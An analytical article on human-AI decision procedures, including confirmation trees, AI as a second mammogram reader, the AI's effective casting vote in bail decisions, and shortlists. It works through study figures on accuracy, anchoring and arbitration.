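A comparison with ordinary AI advice is more relevant to a court or hospital. *Beyond AI advice*, also published in 2026 by Berger and colleagues, compared the tree with such advice using ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

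That average appears to give more weight to datasets with more cases, and more than half the cases came from the rearrest study, where the gain was 5.8 points. If each dataset counts equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points. In four of the ten datasets, the 95% interval for the gain included zero.

The ten datasets suggest almost the opposite of the explanation in *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, a project page describing earlier results. That page attributes the tree's advantage to people copying the AI mistakes they see. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first human answer and the AI's differed.

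| Who settles the disagreement | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 71% | 47% |

People with advice were much better than tiebreakers at rejecting the AI's mistakes, since they only had to keep an answer that was already right. But unlike tiebreakers, they had an earlier answer to defend, and they rejected most of the AI's good advice too.

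In the example with *h* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.8, the AI is right and the first person wrong in 24 of 100 cases, and the reverse is true in 14. At the rates in the table, the tree gains about 8.9 right answers in the first group and loses about 4.6 in the second:

$$24 \times (0.71 - 0.34) - 14 \times (0.80 - 0.47) \approx 4.3$$

This is close to the average gain the researchers found. Advice would become the better option if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements.

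The researchers attribute the result to people's poor ability to tell good advice from bad and their reluctance to change their answers. The reluctance seems to matter more. People with advice sided with the AI in 34% of disagreements when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. For tiebreakers the figures were 71% and 53%, a gap of 18. Tiebreakers were only slightly better at telling when the AI was right, but they sided with it far more often, and it was usually the better choice.

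Some of that reluctance may come from the design of the original experiments. In six of the ten datasets, people had already answered the same cases alone before receiving advice, although in the two colonoscopy datasets they did so at least two weeks earlier. People tend to stick to a first answer, so the tree might have less of an advantage over advice given before they answer.

### Where the tree could disappoint

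The researchers used the answers in these ten datasets, which people had given in other experiments, to calculate what a confirmation tree would have produced. In a real tree, the first doctor would know that an AI was checking her and might try less hard, as the kidney doctors may have done when they knew a suggestion was coming.

The tree also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. It would save work in a hospital where two doctors already read every scan, but a court with one commissioner per hearing would need more commissioners.

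The tree works badly when people are hardly better than chance, because the tiebreaker is close to a coin flip. In the hotel review dataset, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If errors are unrelated, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%. The tree still beat ordinary advice on this dataset by 6.7 points, but people who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy did 6.0 points better than the tree.

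Mistakes that the first person and the AI share are the hardest to catch, because a case gets no further review once the two agree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) illustrates the risk with scans from the NHS, Britain's public health service. When the researchers replaced one of the two human readers with an AI, the new pair detected more cancers overall but missed 40 that the two humans had caught. An institution could send a random sample of agreed cases to a second person, which would at least show how common such mistakes are.

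### An AI as the second reader of mammograms

Breast screening comes closest to using the tree in practice. In the NHS, two people read each mammogram, and others arbitrate if they disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the second reader with an AI, using past scans from 45,602 women. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases.

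The final results were about as good as with two human readers. The AI arrangement caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The detection rates are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. Human screening reads fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at one that arbitrated every recall.

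Arbitration removed most of the AI's main advantage. Of the cancers that doctors originally found only at the next screening, the first reader or the AI flagged 34.0% before arbitration, while two human readers flagged 12.8%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whose cancers it had correctly flagged. They also correctly overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a healthy woman.

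The arbitrators could see the AI's marks on the images, so this was not a test of a blind tiebreaker. They may have dismissed some cancers because they distrusted the marks, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the tool. But in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so its flag was partly luck. Many of these cancers were also very hard to see, and arbitrators who had not seen the AI's marks might have missed them too. Warren and colleagues could have separated these explanations by adding a group of arbitrators who saw only the mammograms.

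*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) studied live screening in which a separate AI reading served as an extra check. The AI sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. The readers dismissed over half of the additional cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. A reader has good reason to overrule the AI when she sees evidence it doesn't use, and a reader who breaks ties needs that evidence even if she never sees the AI's answer.

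Workload is hard to predict from past scans. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that simulations may underestimate how much arbitration a real service would need.

### The AI gets a vote

The tree fully protects each person's judgment, at least in the case at hand, because nobody sees the AI's answer before deciding, but the final decision still depends on the AI.

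Suppose two commissioners would disagree about a defendant, and the AI recommends cash bail. If the commissioner who favours cash bail goes first, she agrees with the AI and the case is closed. If the other goes first, that commissioner disagrees with the AI, so the case goes to the one who favours cash bail, and she decides it. The defendant gets cash bail either way, so the AI's recommendation decides the outcome whenever the two commissioners would disagree, which is 42% of cases in the earlier example.

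At least one human always approves the final decision, as Berger and colleagues emphasise, but the AI helps determine which human's view prevails. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that courts may not use a risk score to determine whether someone goes to prison. A court using the tree would have to explain how the tree's casting vote fits that rule, even though no judge had relied on the score.

Whoever sets the AI's threshold can also bias the vote. If the AI recommended cash bail for everyone, a defendant would need two commissioners to favour a signature bond, and if it never did, imposing cash bail would take two commissioners. In cancer screening, a hospital might reasonably set the threshold to reduce missed tumours. In bail, the threshold determines how many commissioners must be convinced before a defendant goes free, so a legislature or a court should set it rather than a software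 supplier.

### Choosing from the AI's shortlist

Some AI systems narrow the options and leave the final choice to a person. A diagnostic tool might give a doctor its two most likely diagnoses. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses when this works better than letting the person or the AI choose alone.

In their main model, the AI and the doctor each rank all the options, and rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. The probability of a ranking is proportional to

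$$e^{-\phi \times \text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}$$

where a higher φ means greater accuracy. They proved that if the two are equally accurate, rank the options independently and the AI shows its top two, the doctor is more likely to pick the best option than either would be alone.

Suppose an AI and a doctor independently rank three possible diagnoses, and each ranking becomes half as likely with every additional pair it puts in the wrong order. Each would put the right diagnosis first 57.1% of the time. If the doctor instead picks whichever of the AI's top two she ranked higher herself, she is right 59.9% of the time. The AI has removed an option that might have misled her, and she can still correct the AI's order for the remaining two.

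Now suppose she sees the AI's order first and anchors on it completely. In the model, she treats that order as the truth and then makes her own random mistakes in following it. The AI puts the right diagnosis first with probability 4/7 and second with probability 2/7, and she keeps its order for the two options with probability 2/3. Her chance of choosing correctly is

$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{7} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{10}{21} \approx 47.6\%$$

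She now does worse than the AI alone, because she adds her own mistakes to its ranking without adding any information. Donahue and colleagues proved that full anchoring always has this effect in their model, regardless of how accurate the person and the AI are or how many options the AI leaves out. In simulations with weaker anchoring, the joint choice could still do better if the list was short.

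Independence also helps less when the AI is much better than the person. When two of three options are shown, a clearly more accurate AI usually does better alone, but a more accurate person can still gain from a somewhat weaker AI.

Experiments with real lists give mixed evidence of anchoring. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a suspect and three possible matches with randomly assigned confidence scores. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the lowest). But the scores had no detectable effect on the final choice. Among those who picked a match, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score and 33.6% chose the one with the lowest.

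Professional fingerprint examiners seemed to be influenced by the order of candidate prints on a list. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers secretly shuffled the results of a database search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have since proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list. That would hide the computer's ranking but not its choice of candidates, so an examiner could still assume that the right print is on the list.
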